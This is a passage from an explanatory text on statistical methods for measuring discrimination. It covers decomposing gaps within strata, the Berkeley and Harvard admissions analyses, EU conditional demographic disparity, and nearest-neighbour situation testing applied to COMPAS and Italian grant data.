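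For the police data, the researchers estimated risk from about a million stops in 2008 and 2009 and applied the estimates to 1.2 million stops in the next two years. This produced the 15-point gap. The kitchen sink model had given a gap of only 3 or 4 points because it also adjusted for things like "furtive movements", which officers recorded as a reason for suspicion. Such factors were correlated with race but were poor predictors of weapons. The gap was still above 7.5 points after the researchers allowed for errors as large as those caused by deleting 20 important columns.

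A 15-point gap does not show that officers acted out of prejudice. In the earlier version, the researchers simulated frisks using probabilities that did not depend on race, and the kitchen sink model correctly found almost no difference in treatment. Yet compared with white pedestrians of equal risk, Black pedestrians had about 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic pedestrians about 1.7 times, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on signs that had little to do with weapons. The method measures unjustified harm, so its result is relevant to the employer's or agency's justification in a disparate impact case.

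It also assumes that risk is the only legitimate consideration. A police department might argue that frisks deter crime more effectively in some neighbourhoods. The earlier version therefore also held location fixed. The odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians and stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians, so location explained little of the disparity.

The method's weakest point is the outcome data. Officers learn whether someone has a weapon only if they frisk that person, so the risk model is fitted only to people whom officers chose to frisk and has to extrapolate to the rest. Prejudice can also affect the outcome data. Suppose an employer measures productivity by supervisors' appraisals, and supervisors underrate women. The model will then underestimate how productive female applicants would be, and rejecting them will look justified. Whether a frisk turns up a weapon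 depends much less on anyone's judgement than an appraisal does. Some decisions have no agreed outcome. Jung and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where colleges care about several things that are hard to quantify.

### The Harvard admissions dispute

The best-known recent dispute over which characteristics to include concerned college admissions. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging, among other things, that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Each side hired a prominent economist to testify, Peter Arcidiacono for the group and David Card for Harvard. Both used the same admissions files, but Arcidiacono found a substantial penalty against Asian Americans and Card found no statistically significant one.

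Much of the argument concerned the personal rating, a score that admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as integrity, courage and kindness. Asian American applicants tended to score lower on it than white applicants with similar records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found that, under Arcidiacono's model, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of one of the better scores, compared with 21.6% if race had played no part. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating, and the court accepted that the negative relationship between Asian American identity and the rating was statistically significant.

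Arcidiacono left Harvard's personal rating out of his preferred model of admissions. He argued that race influenced the rating, making it a mediator, so including it would hide part of the discrimination (included-variable bias). In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card replied that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that leaving it out was unjustified. He argued that Harvard looks for many kinds of excellence besides academic achievement, and that white and Asian American applicants differ on average in several of them. Leaving out the rating would then make those differences look like discrimination (omitted-variable bias).

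In *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2020) prefer a model that leaves out the personal rating. It implies that, without a penalty, Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a rate 19% higher, for example about 6% instead of 5%. Adding the rating cuts the penalty by less than half, so the rating cannot account for the whole disagreement with Card. The economists also disagreed over whether to include recruited athletes, children of alumni and other applicants who get special consideration, as Card did, and over whether the effect of race could vary between kinds of applicant. Arcidiacono and colleagues disclose that Arcidiacono was the plaintiffs' expert witness and Kinsler their consultant, though the plaintiffs did not fund the paper.

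The paper also argues that omitted characteristics are unlikely to overturn the result. Asian American applicants were substantially stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that help with admission, and the model predicts Harvard's decisions extremely well, so unrecorded qualities could explain the penalty only if they favoured white applicants and mattered a good deal. This argument is reasonable, but applicants who are stronger in one area need not be stronger in another, and Card's position was that some non-academic qualities did favour white applicants.

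Harvard's officers gave the rating, usually when they could see the applicant's race, so it was part of the conduct on trial. Under the timing rule, that is a good reason not to treat it as a neutral fact about the applicant. But officers based it partly on essays and teachers' letters, which the economists could not fully capture in their data. If Asian American applicants had weaker letters, their low ratings may be due to their teachers or to real differences, and not to Harvard. The rating probably mixed information with bias. If so, a model that includes it tends to understate the penalty and a model that excludes it tends to overstate it, so an analyst should report both.

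The trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, but it did not decide which economist's model was better.

### Whether anyone is "the same except for race"

Both economists assumed that one can compare applicants who are alike in every relevant respect except race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, rejected that assumption in 2019. Leavitt quotes her as saying that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" of the kind an experimenter gives to one group and withholds from another.

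Her objection starts from the view that race is a social category, and that people's position in it helps to determine where they live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. These things are part of what it means to belong to the group, so an analyst cannot subtract them and still have race left to measure. A Black and a white applicant may have the same address, school, family income and grades, but the Black applicant may have had to overcome more to get those grades, and few Black applicants may have that record at all. Holding more characteristics fixed makes the comparison less representative of the lives of most people in either group.

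This makes the third question in the procedure much harder. If race shapes a person's whole record, almost every column is a possible mediator. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a related worry that there may be no firm boundary between the things that make up race, which a test should vary, and those merely connected with it, which a test should hold fixed. According to Leavitt, some critics would give up this way of detecting discrimination, while others hold that studying the effects of race always involves making moral judgements. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to address the objection by letting a person's other characteristics change along with the protected attribute.

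The usual reply is to study how a decision-maker responds to perceived race instead, as the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested in 2011. Gaebler and colleagues define this effect for prosecutors. Studying it doesn't require any claim about what a person's life would have been like as a member of another race. Researchers have tested employers this way by sending them job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. With existing records, analysts look for files that were alike when the decision-maker received them.

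The reply works for the question it addresses. It makes the third question manageable, because whatever was in the file before the decision-maker perceived the person's race counts as given. But it sets aside everything that happened earlier, including the unequal schooling or policing that Kohler-Hausmann considers part of race itself. Perceived race is also hard to isolate, because a name can suggest a person's class as well as race, and an employer may respond to both.

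For a computer model, the test can be exact. d'Alessandro and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows all of a model's inputs can run it twice on the same case, changing only the protected attribute, and see whether the output changes. But most models in lending, medicine and criminal justice do not take race as an input, so the output would not change. A lending model that rejects people because of their postcode would therefore pass. To detect that harm, the auditor has to decide whether a postcode is a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

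## Comparing within strata: the explained and unexplained parts of a gap

After choosing the explanatory attributes that make people comparable, an analyst can hold them fixed most directly by sorting people into strata. Each stratum contains everyone with the same values of those attributes. If programme is the only explanatory attribute, the invented university has two strata, medicine and computer science, and men are ten points ahead in both. The raw gap is 22 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues worked out how to split this gap into an explained part, which arises because men and women applied to different programmes, and an unexplained part, which is the rest.

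### Splitting the gap step by step

Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts requires estimating how large it would have been if each programme had treated men and women alike. This estimate needs a fair rate for each stratum, meaning the acceptance rate both groups would have had without discrimination. The record does not contain fair rates, so Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate each one as the mean of the two groups' actual rates. The calculation has four steps.

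1. Find the fair rates. In medicine the mean of 15% and 25% is 20%, and in computer science the mean of 35% and 45% is 40%.
2. Apply them to the programmes people actually chose. Men would have had an overall rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%, and women 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.
3. Subtract to get the explained part, 36% − 24% = 12 points.
4. Subtract that from the raw gap to get the unexplained part, 22 − 12 = 10 points.

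For a general formula, let f and d be the shares of the favoured and deprived groups that belong to a given stratum, and let F and D be the two groups' acceptance rates in it. Then:

explained part = sum over strata of (f − d) × (F + D)/2

unexplained part = sum over strata of (f + d)/2 × (F − D)

The second formula follows from the first. Each stratum contributes fF − dD to the raw gap, and subtracting its explained part leaves (f + d)(F − D)/2. The unexplained part is therefore a weighted average of the gaps within the strata, where each stratum's weight is the mean of the two groups' shares in that stratum. At the university, both weights are one half and both gaps are ten points, so the average is ten points.

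The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955, long before data mining, as a way of comparing rates in two populations. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often, and her method separates the two contributions. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently applied the idea to wage gaps using regression, which can handle characteristics such as years of experience without sorting people into strata. A regression for each group estimates how much each characteristic adds to pay. The explained part of the gap is the difference in average characteristics, valued at one common set of these estimates, and the unexplained part is the rest. If the only characteristics are the strata themselves and the common estimates are the means of the two groups' estimates, the Oaxaca–Blinder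 result is identical to the formula above. The method's main weakness, long known to economists, is that the split can change with the choice of common estimates.

### How the fair rate changes the answer

Žliobaitė and colleagues justify using the mean with a simple model of biased decisions. The decision-maker scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, deducts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The bias changes the result only for people whose merit scores are near the threshold. Some men just below it are accepted and a similar proportion of women just above it are rejected, so the fair acceptance rate lies about halfway between the two observed rates.

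Other kinds of bias would imply other fair rates. The fair rate is the men's if the university treats men normally and marks women down, and the women's if it treats women normally and favours men. The analyst could also use the pooled rate, the programme's acceptance rate for all its applicants. The table compares the results for the invented university and for a variant in which medicine accepts 20% of both sexes, so only computer science favours men. The variant's raw gap is 17 points.

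| Fair rate used | Unexplained part, invented university | Unexplained part, variant |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 10 points | 2 points |
| Women's rate | 10 points | 8 points |
| Mean of the two | 10 points | 5 points |
| Pooled rate | 6.4 points | 3.2 points |

The first three choices give the same result for the invented university because both programmes have the same gap, but they give different results in the variant because they weight the programmes differently. Using the men's rate weights each programme's gap by the share of women who applied to it, and only a fifth of the women applied to computer science, where the gap is. Accepting women at the men's rates in the variant would raise the women's overall acceptance rate by two points, while accepting men at the women's rates would lower the men's by eight.

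The pooled rates for the invented university are 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science. (The original paper misprints the second as 44%.) They differ by 26 points instead of 20, which raises the explained part to 15.6 points and leaves only 6.4 unexplained. Medicine's pooled rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treats worse, so the calculation attributes an effect of discrimination to the programme itself. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooled rates because they would make programmes popular with women look more selective than they are. In terms of the weighted average, the pooled weights add up to only 0.64, so the result understates the ten-point gap in both programmes.

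Pooled rates are useful when the number of places is fixed. Under the mean rates, medicine would accept 200 people, but it has only 170 places. If it filled those 170 places without regard to sex, and computer science did the same with its 430, men would still be 15.6 points ahead overall. The 6.4 points are how much the raw gap would shrink. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of acceptances suits scholarships, jobs and university places, while a fixed standard suits loans and salaries, where everyone who qualifies can succeed. By that reasoning, their own university example has a fixed number of places, but they use the mean rates for it.

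The choice should depend on the question. The mean is suitable for measuring how differently comparable people fare, while pooled rates are better for predicting how equal treatment would change the overall figures of an institution with limited places. The analyst can use the favoured group's rates to estimate how many members of the deprived group lost out. At the invented university, that estimate is 100 women.

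Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, average the gaps directly, without computing a fair rate, and weight each stratum by its share of everyone in the data. This method also gives ten points for the university, and it always matches the mean-rate method when the two groups are equal in size. If one group is much larger, its members largely determine the weights.

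### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known use of strata to explain a gap concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Chance could not plausibly explain a nine-point gap among so many applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible. Few departments had a statistically significant difference, and about as many departments appeared to favour women as men. When the researchers combined the departments' results properly, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

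In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a textbook account of the study, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give the figures for the six largest departments, which had over a third of the applicants.

| Department | Men accepted | Women accepted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
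| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and only a slightly lower one in the other two, yet their overall rate was much lower. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. Only 7% of the women applied to those two, and the rest applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates using the same weights for both sexes, the rate was 39% for men and 43% for women.

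This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within each stratum disappears or reverses in the combined data. It requires acceptance rates to differ between strata and the two groups to be distributed differently across them. It can also hide discrimination. Suppose the invented university kept its acceptance rates for men and women in each programme, but 80% of the men applied to medicine and 80% of the women to computer science. It would then accept 31% of the women and 29% of the men overall, even though the women's acceptance rate would still be ten points lower than the men's in each programme.

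Applying the mean-rate formula to the six Berkeley departments gives an explained part of about 18 points and an unexplained part of about −4, which add up to the raw gap of 14 points. Nearly all of the −4 comes from department A, and the contributions of the other five almost cancel out. The difference in department A is too large to attribute to chance (z is about −5). Either the department favoured women or the 108 women who applied were stronger candidates than the 825 men, but the table has no data on qualifications, so it is impossible to tell which from the table alone. The same uncertainty affects the departments with nearly equal rates, since equal rates are fair only if the men and women who applied were about equally qualified.

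Žliobaitė and colleagues take the Berkeley study to show that there was no discrimination. That conclusion holds only if the choice of department is a legitimate explanation, which depends on who is suspected of discriminating. Each admissions committee judged only the people who applied to its own department, so the committees did not cause the 18 explained points. But if the university decided how many places each department had, and provided fewer in the fields that women tended to choose without a good reason, its own policy caused some of the explained part. The figures give little evidence that the committees were biased against women, but they do not rule out every form of discrimination by the university.

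### Income data from two countries

Žliobaitė and colleagues also applied their formula to two sets of census records, with sex as the protected attribute. They used a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult data set, which comes from the US census, and counted a high income as the positive decision. For the other set, which described 60,420 people from the Dutch census of 2001, the positive decision was having a high-income profession. They repeated the calculation with each of the other columns in turn as the explanatory attribute.

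In the Adult data, the unexplained part of the gap between men and women varied greatly with the column used to explain it. Race explained none of the gap, as expected, because the proportion of women is similar in each racial group. Education and occupation explained little, age and weekly working hours explained some, and family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", explained a large part. An attribute can explain a lot of the gap because it is a good reason for different incomes or because it is a proxy for sex, as family relationship largely is, and the formula does not separate these two cases. In the Dutch data, most columns were less strongly related to sex and explained less. The main exceptions were education level, age and economic activity.

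The researchers then trained a decision tree, a model that classifies people through a series of simple questions, on records without the sex column. Its predictions still contained an unexplained gap, especially for the Adult data. To show how this happens, the researchers simulated 10,000 men and 10,000 women with random test scores from 1 to 100. In one version, an imaginary university accepted men who scored above 65 and women who scored above 75, regardless of programme.

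Suppose 80% of the women apply to medicine and 80% of the men to computer science. Among applicants with scores from 66 to 75, the university rejected the women and accepted the men. Most medicine applicants in this range are women, and most computer science applicants in it are men. A model that uses only scores and programmes will therefore match these decisions best with a cut-off of 75 for medicine and 65 for computer science. It will accept 33% of the men and 27% of the women without using sex as an input. If both sexes chose the programmes in equal proportions, the model could not reproduce the bias.

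An analyst can easily miss this six-point gap by calculating the fair rates from the model's predictions. The model treats men and women identically within each programme, so those rates would explain the whole gap. The fair rates need to come from the original decisions, where the mean of the men's and women's rates is 30% in both programmes. Because that mean doesn't differ by programme, all six points are unexplained.

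If programme is a legitimate explanation for the gap, forcing the two groups' overall acceptance rates to be equal can reverse the discrimination. The invented university could accept 30% of each sex by taking 26% of the women and 14% of the men in medicine, and 46% of the women and 34% of the men in computer science. The raw gap would be zero, but the acceptance rate for men would be 12 points lower than for women in both programmes.

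Žliobaitė and colleagues found reversals of this kind in the census data. When they changed the Adult records to remove the whole raw gap and trained a model on the result, the unexplained part became negative for several explanatory attributes, which means the model favoured women. The reversal was clear for marital status and smaller for age and working hours. But marital status is a doubtful explanation for the gap, and the researchers left it out of a later experiment because it was so closely correlated with sex. Working hours are easier to defend as a reason for different incomes, so the smaller reversal for that attribute is better evidence.

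Their own methods corrected the records separately within each stratum, moving both groups to the mean rate. On the Adult data, this brought the unexplained part close to zero in almost every case and lowered the model's accuracy by at most 5%. Some loss was expected because they measured accuracy against the original, biased decisions. The methods worked less well on the Dutch data.

### Conditional demographic disparity and European law

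*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposes a related measure for use in European courts. The EU's ban on indirect discrimination, unlike the American four-fifths rule, sets no numerical threshold. According to the paper, judges have decided case by case which groups to compare and how large a difference matters, often relying on common sense instead of statistics. That works for familiar situations, such as a rule that disadvantages part-time workers, most of whom are women. Wachter and colleagues doubt that it will work for algorithms, which can disadvantage people in ways that nobody would guess. They want developers to give courts a standard set of figures, as an "early warning system", and leave judges to decide what is legal.

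The measure they recommend is conditional demographic disparity. It looks at the composition of the people accepted and rejected, among those who share the explanatory attributes. There is a disparity if the deprived group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted:

disparity = deprived group's share of the rejected − deprived group's share of the accepted

| | Women among the rejected | Women among the accepted | Disparity | Difference in acceptance rates |
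|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole university | 57.9% | 31.7% | 26.2 points | 22 points |
| Medicine | 81.9% | 70.6% | 11.3 points | 10 points |
| Computer science | 22.8% | 16.3% | 6.5 points | 10 points |

Wachter and colleagues summarise the strata with an average weighted by the number of applicants. Each programme at the invented university has a thousand applicants, so the programmes count equally and the average disparity is 8.9 points, down from 26.2 for the university as a whole. Across the six Berkeley departments, women were 46% of the rejected and 32% of the accepted overall. After averaging by department, they were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the accepted, a small difference in women's favour. Wachter and colleagues attribute the variation between departments to chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for department A.

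Wachter and colleagues base the measure on what they call the European Court of Justice's "gold standard", from a 1999 case, *Seymour-Smith*. British workers needed two years with the same employer before they could claim unfair dismissal, and the question was whether this rule put women at a disadvantage. The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues emphasise that this covers both the people who benefit and the people who lose. Some courts have considered only the losers, for example by asking whether most of them were women.

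A test that counts only the people harmed gives small minorities little protection. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees whose decision harms all 10 Black employees. If the test is whether Black people form a majority of those harmed, the company can pass by harming 10 white employees as well. Counting the unharmed employees too would show that the decision harmed every Black employee but only a tenth of the white employees.

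The Court's wording, however, describes something very close to a comparison of acceptance rates. The ordinary difference in rates therefore fits *Seymour-Smith* at least as well as a comparison of who makes up the accepted and the rejected. Wachter and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree about equality, since the shares are equal exactly when the acceptance rates are. They can disagree about how large a disparity is. If q is the deprived group's share of the applicants and a is the acceptance rate for everyone together, then:

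disparity = difference in acceptance rates × q(1 − q) ÷ a(1 − a)

In medicine the disparity is 0.10 × (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.17 × 0.83), or 11.3 points. Computer science has the same difference in rates and an equally uneven mix of applicants, but its disparity is only 6.5 points because its acceptance rate is closer to one half.

The formula also produces a small disparity when the deprived group is a small minority. Suppose a university accepts 41% of the favoured group and 19% of the deprived group, the same overall rates as in the invented example, but the deprived group makes up only 2% of applicants. The disparity falls from 26.2 percentage points to 1.8, although members of the deprived group are no more likely to be accepted. A court shown only that figure could dismiss a serious difference in treatment, which Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid. They prefer to report the underlying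 shares, which are more informative here: the deprived group would be 2.7% of the rejected applicants and 0.9% of the accepted ones.

A ratio of the two shares handles small groups better. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, divide the smaller share by the larger, so that 1 means equality and 0 means complete discrimination. The ratio is 0.86 for medicine and 0.71 for computer science, so computer science now looks worse. Always dividing the smaller share by the larger conceals which group is worse off. The difference in acceptance rates is easier to interpret than either version, and an analyst preparing figures for a European court could report it alongside the shares.

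Whichever measure a court uses, someone has to choose the explanatory attributes, and Wachter and colleagues want judges to do it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues had no legal or other experts to consult when they tested the measure on three data sets. They held fixed the number of previous convictions when the outcome was reoffending, education when it was income, and grade average when it was law school admission, and they acknowledge that these choices were arbitrary. Holding an attribute fixed also conflicts somewhat with the aims of the law as Wachter and colleagues understand them, because it accepts any existing inequality in that attribute. For the invented university, this means accepting 12 of the 22 points. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell instead recommend measures that help to achieve equality in practice and not only on paper.

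### When strata become too thin

A single explanatory attribute is rarely enough, and each additional one divides the data further. Suppose an analyst at the invented university also wanted to hold fixed a test score, measured from 1 to 100. The two programmes would become 200 strata with an average of ten applicants each. A typical medicine stratum would contain eight women and two men, so the men's acceptance rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. About 13% of the medicine strata would have no men at all, and a similar proportion of the computer science strata would have no women.

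A stratum with only one group has no gap to measure. Liu and colleagues set the gap to zero there, which makes discrimination look smaller than it is. At the university, about a tenth of the applicants would be in one-sex strata, and counting their gap as zero would lower the average by about a tenth. With ten or more attributes, hardly anyone would share a stratum with anyone else. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that the measured discrimination would then disappear only because there was nobody to compare people with. Leaving out the one-sex strata avoids the false zeros, but the result describes only the remaining applicants.

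The simplest remedy is to use broader categories. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues divided the law school applicants' grade averages into three bands, with the middle band running from 2.5 to 3.4. This keeps the strata large, but it treats an applicant with 2.5 as comparable to one with 3.4. If one group's grades are mostly near the bottom of the band and the other's are mostly near the top, some of the gap within the band reflects that difference in grades.

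Žliobaitė and colleagues used k-means clustering to group people who were similar on many attributes at once, and treated each cluster as a stratum. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters. They left out sex and income because the clusters should not be formed from the protected attribute or the decision itself. They also removed relationship, marital status and occupation as too closely correlated with sex. With 5 to 16 clusters on the Adult data, forcing equal overall rates again produced a gap in women's favour, while correcting the records within each cluster removed the unexplained part of the gap.

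Clusters are harder to defend than programmes or job titles, because nobody chose them as a legitimate reason for a decision. Iritie and Lenders, in *From Laws to Algorithms*, object that clustering gives every attribute equal importance, even though some matter much more to the decision. They also note that it comes with no guidance on how many clusters to use. With too few clusters, each one can contain quite different people, and with too many, the strata again contain few people. Analysts who use clustering should repeat the calculation with several numbers of clusters and report how much the unexplained part changes.

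## Comparing each person with the most similar people in both groups

Strata and clusters sort people into fixed categories in advance, so a person near the edge of one category may have more in common with people in the next. An analyst can avoid this by starting from a single rejected applicant and finding the people in each group who most resemble her. The idea comes from a legal practice called situation testing.

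### Live tests with matched pairs

In a live test, an investigator sends two people, called testers, through the same selection process, such as applying for a job, renting a flat or getting into a nightclub. The testers differ in the protected attribute (one may be Black and the other white, for example), but the investigator chooses and trains them to seem equally suitable. A significant difference in how they fare is prima facie evidence of discrimination, meaning that it proves the claim unless the other side can rebut it. Other experiments use the same method with fictitious résumés instead of testers.

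Public bodies in several European countries use such tests. Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, summarises presentations on tests for discrimination against tenants in Austria and tests of disabled people's access to public buildings in the Czech Republic. Some national jurisdictions accept the results as evidence, according to *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, a chapter of the Handbook on European non-discrimination law. But people who apply for a job only to test the employer may have no claim of their own. In *Circumstances irrelevant for the finding of discrimination*, the same handbook describes the case of Nils-Johannes Kratzer, a lawyer who applied for a job at an insurance company solely to bring a discrimination complaint. The EU's Court of Justice held that the directives on equal treatment at work did not protect him.

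Past records do not have that problem, since the people in them generally wanted the job or loan they applied for. But nobody has matched these people in advance, so the analyst has to find the pairs.

### The same test on past records

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned situation testing into a search through a file of decisions. "k-NN" stands for "k nearest neighbours", the k people in the file who are most similar to a given person. The test has four steps.

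1. Pick a member of the deprived group who got the negative decision. She is called the complainant, whether or not she has complained.
2. Find her k nearest neighbours in the deprived group and her k nearest neighbours in the favoured group, using only characteristics that may legitimately affect the decision.
3. Subtract the rejection rate of the favoured neighbours from the rejection rate of the deprived neighbours.
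4. Flag the case if the difference reaches a chosen threshold.

The result is a conditional gap measured among the people most similar to one person, instead of within a stratum. Luong and colleagues repeat the test for every rejected member of the deprived group, then train a model to describe what the flagged cases have in common. They also suggest reversing the flagged decisions before using the records to train a new decision-making model.

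Suppose the invented university rejected a woman who applied to medicine, and the analyst sets k at 8. The university also rejected six of the eight women most similar to her, but only two of the eight most similar men:

difference = 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.50

This looks like a very large gap. The standard error used earlier for the raw gap shows how uncertain it is:

95% interval = 0.50 ± 1.96 × √[(0.75 × 0.25)/8 + (0.25 × 0.75)/8] = 0.50 ± 0.42

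The interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest difference to near-total exclusion. Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula is unreliable for so few people. If the university had rejected eight of these 16 people at random, at least six of the eight would have been women about 7% of the time. The formula fails completely in extreme cases. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* reports one in which a simulated bank rejected all 16 women and accepted all 16 men in the comparison, and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if there were no uncertainty.

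An analyst who tests a thousand rejected women at the 5% level should expect up to about 50 flags by chance, even if the university treats everyone alike. The flags are also not independent, because one successful man can be a neighbour of many rejected women. A single flag is a good reason to reread that woman's file, but it is weak evidence that the university discriminated against her.

### Choosing k, the threshold and the distance

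A larger k reduces the influence of chance but brings in people who are less similar. If k is large enough to include everyone, each complainant's difference is the raw gap between the two groups. Live situation tests commonly use about 30 comparisons, according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing*.

The effect of a threshold depends on k, the number of neighbours in each group. Some laws and court cases have treated a difference of more than five percentage points as prima facie evidence of discrimination. But with eight neighbours in each group, the difference can change only in steps of 12.5 points, so thresholds of five and ten points both flag every case with at least one more rejection among the women than among the men.

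The choice of distance, the number that expresses how different two people are, matters most. A common version takes each characteristic in turn and averages the results:

- for a category, such as the programme, the distance is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't;
- for a number, such as a test score, it is the difference between the two people divided by the range of values in the file.

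Suppose the analyst at the invented university uses the programme and a test score from 1 to 100. A man who applied to the same programme as the complainant but scored ten points lower is at a distance of 0.05, while a man with the same score who applied to the other programme is at 0.50. A different programme therefore counts as much as a 99-point difference in test score, although nobody chose that weighting.

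*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented table of loan applicants. A bank refused a Black applicant who had defaulted on an earlier loan and asked for between 20,000 and 30,000. One white applicant asked for the same amount but had never defaulted, and another had defaulted but asked for less. If every characteristic counts equally, both are equally similar to the Black applicant, although a bank would presumably care much more about the default than about the amount. The table also contains postcodes, which differ by race. Including them in the comparison would favour white applicants from the Black applicant's own area, whom the bank will also have refused if it avoids that area.

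### Learning the distance from the data

Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, give each characteristic a weight and let a computer work out the weights from the records:

distance = √[sum of weight × (difference in the characteristic)²]

The computer looks for weights that put people who got the same decision close together and people who got different decisions far apart. It compares people only within their own group, so that proxies for group membership get little weight. Suppose a bank favours white applicants, and Black and white applicants live in different postcodes. Postcode then predicts the decision across all applicants, but it predicts very little among Black applicants alone or white applicants alone, so its weight is close to zero. Credit history predicts decisions within both groups, so it gets a high weight. Lenders and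 Calders found that their distance measure improved the results of situation testing, especially when the data contained irrelevant characteristics.

The weights reflect how the bank made its decisions, which may not be how it should have made them. Under redlining, for example, the postcode predicts decisions even within each group, so it gets a high weight and the test misses the harm. The analyst still has to review the weights and remove any characteristic that does not justify a difference in decisions.

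*Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data* (Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa, 2024) deals with proxies more directly, by reducing the influence of characteristics correlated with the protected attribute. In its small example of hiring in the technology industry, part-time work is a proxy for sex. Once sex and part-time work lose their influence, the closest match for a man hired as a cybersecurity analyst is a woman with the same experience who applied for the same kind of job and didn't get it. The method has the opposite weakness to learned weights, because it can discount a characteristic that is correlated with sex but is still a good reason for a decision, as working hours may be for pay. Other methods weight the people in a neighbourhood by their propensity scores, the estimated probability that each belongs to the deprived group.

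### Limiting the distance and testing for chance

A person's k nearest neighbours may not be similar to that person. Iritie and Lenders found an example in data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. For one 45-year-old Black defendant with 38 prior offences, the most similar white defendant was 56 and had 17. A test that always takes k neighbours would treat these two as comparable.

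Iritie and Lenders therefore drop k and compare each person with everyone within a maximum distance. To set this limit, they measure the distance from each person in the file to their nearest neighbour, then take the largest that is not an outlier by a standard statistical rule. Anyone with no neighbour from the other group within the limit gets no score. They also replace the fixed threshold with a significance test, so a person whose difference could easily be due to chance gets no score either.

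Their version also measures favouritism. For a member of the favoured group who got the positive decision, they take the rejection rate among similar people in the deprived group and subtract the rate among similar people in the favoured group. They also correct an omission in Lenders and Calders's test, which uses only the acceptance rate among the nearest members of the favoured group. In the invented medicine example, that rate is 75%, and it would still be 75% if the university had accepted all eight of the similar women.

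Iritie and Lenders tried their method on COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They treated a low risk score as the positive decision, Black defendants as the deprived group and white defendants as the favoured group. Only Black defendants rated medium or high risk and white defendants rated low risk were eligible for a score from the method.

| Result | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|
| No close enough neighbours | about 17% |
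| Too little data for the significance test | about 44% |
| Difference not significant | about 27% |
| Received a score | about 12% |

The method flagged 221 Black defendants, while Lenders and Calders's older test flagged none. The older test bases its threshold on the scores of rejected members of the favoured group. For these data the threshold was 1.12, so the test could not flag anyone, because its score is an acceptance rate and cannot exceed 1.

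The average score was 0.31, compared with a raw gap of about 0.24 between white and Black defendants. Iritie and Lenders average only the significant scores, and small differences are seldom significant, so their average would tend to be high even if the typical gap were modest. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the gap grows when one compares similar defendants.

The learned weights are also a reason for caution. The two most influential columns record whether a defendant reoffended and how serious the charge was. Iritie and Lenders describe them as the defendant's offence history, but in the data that the news organisation ProPublica compiled, these columns refer to offences after the COMPAS assessment, which the risk score could not have taken into account.

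### Research grants in Italy

The most detailed application to real decisions concerns grants for young scientists. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, studied 3,790 proposals submitted to a 2008 call by the Italian Ministry of University and Research. The call had two programmes, one for untenured researchers aged up to 33 and one for tenured researchers aged up to 39. Reviewers gave each proposal four scores, and only those with full marks on all four went on to an interview.

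| Programme | Women who passed the review | Men who passed the review | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tenure | 31 of 923 (3.4%) | 43 of 881 (4.9%) | 1.5 points | 0.69 |
| With tenure | 31 of 792 (3.9%) | 100 of 1,194 (8.4%) | 4.5 points | 0.47 |

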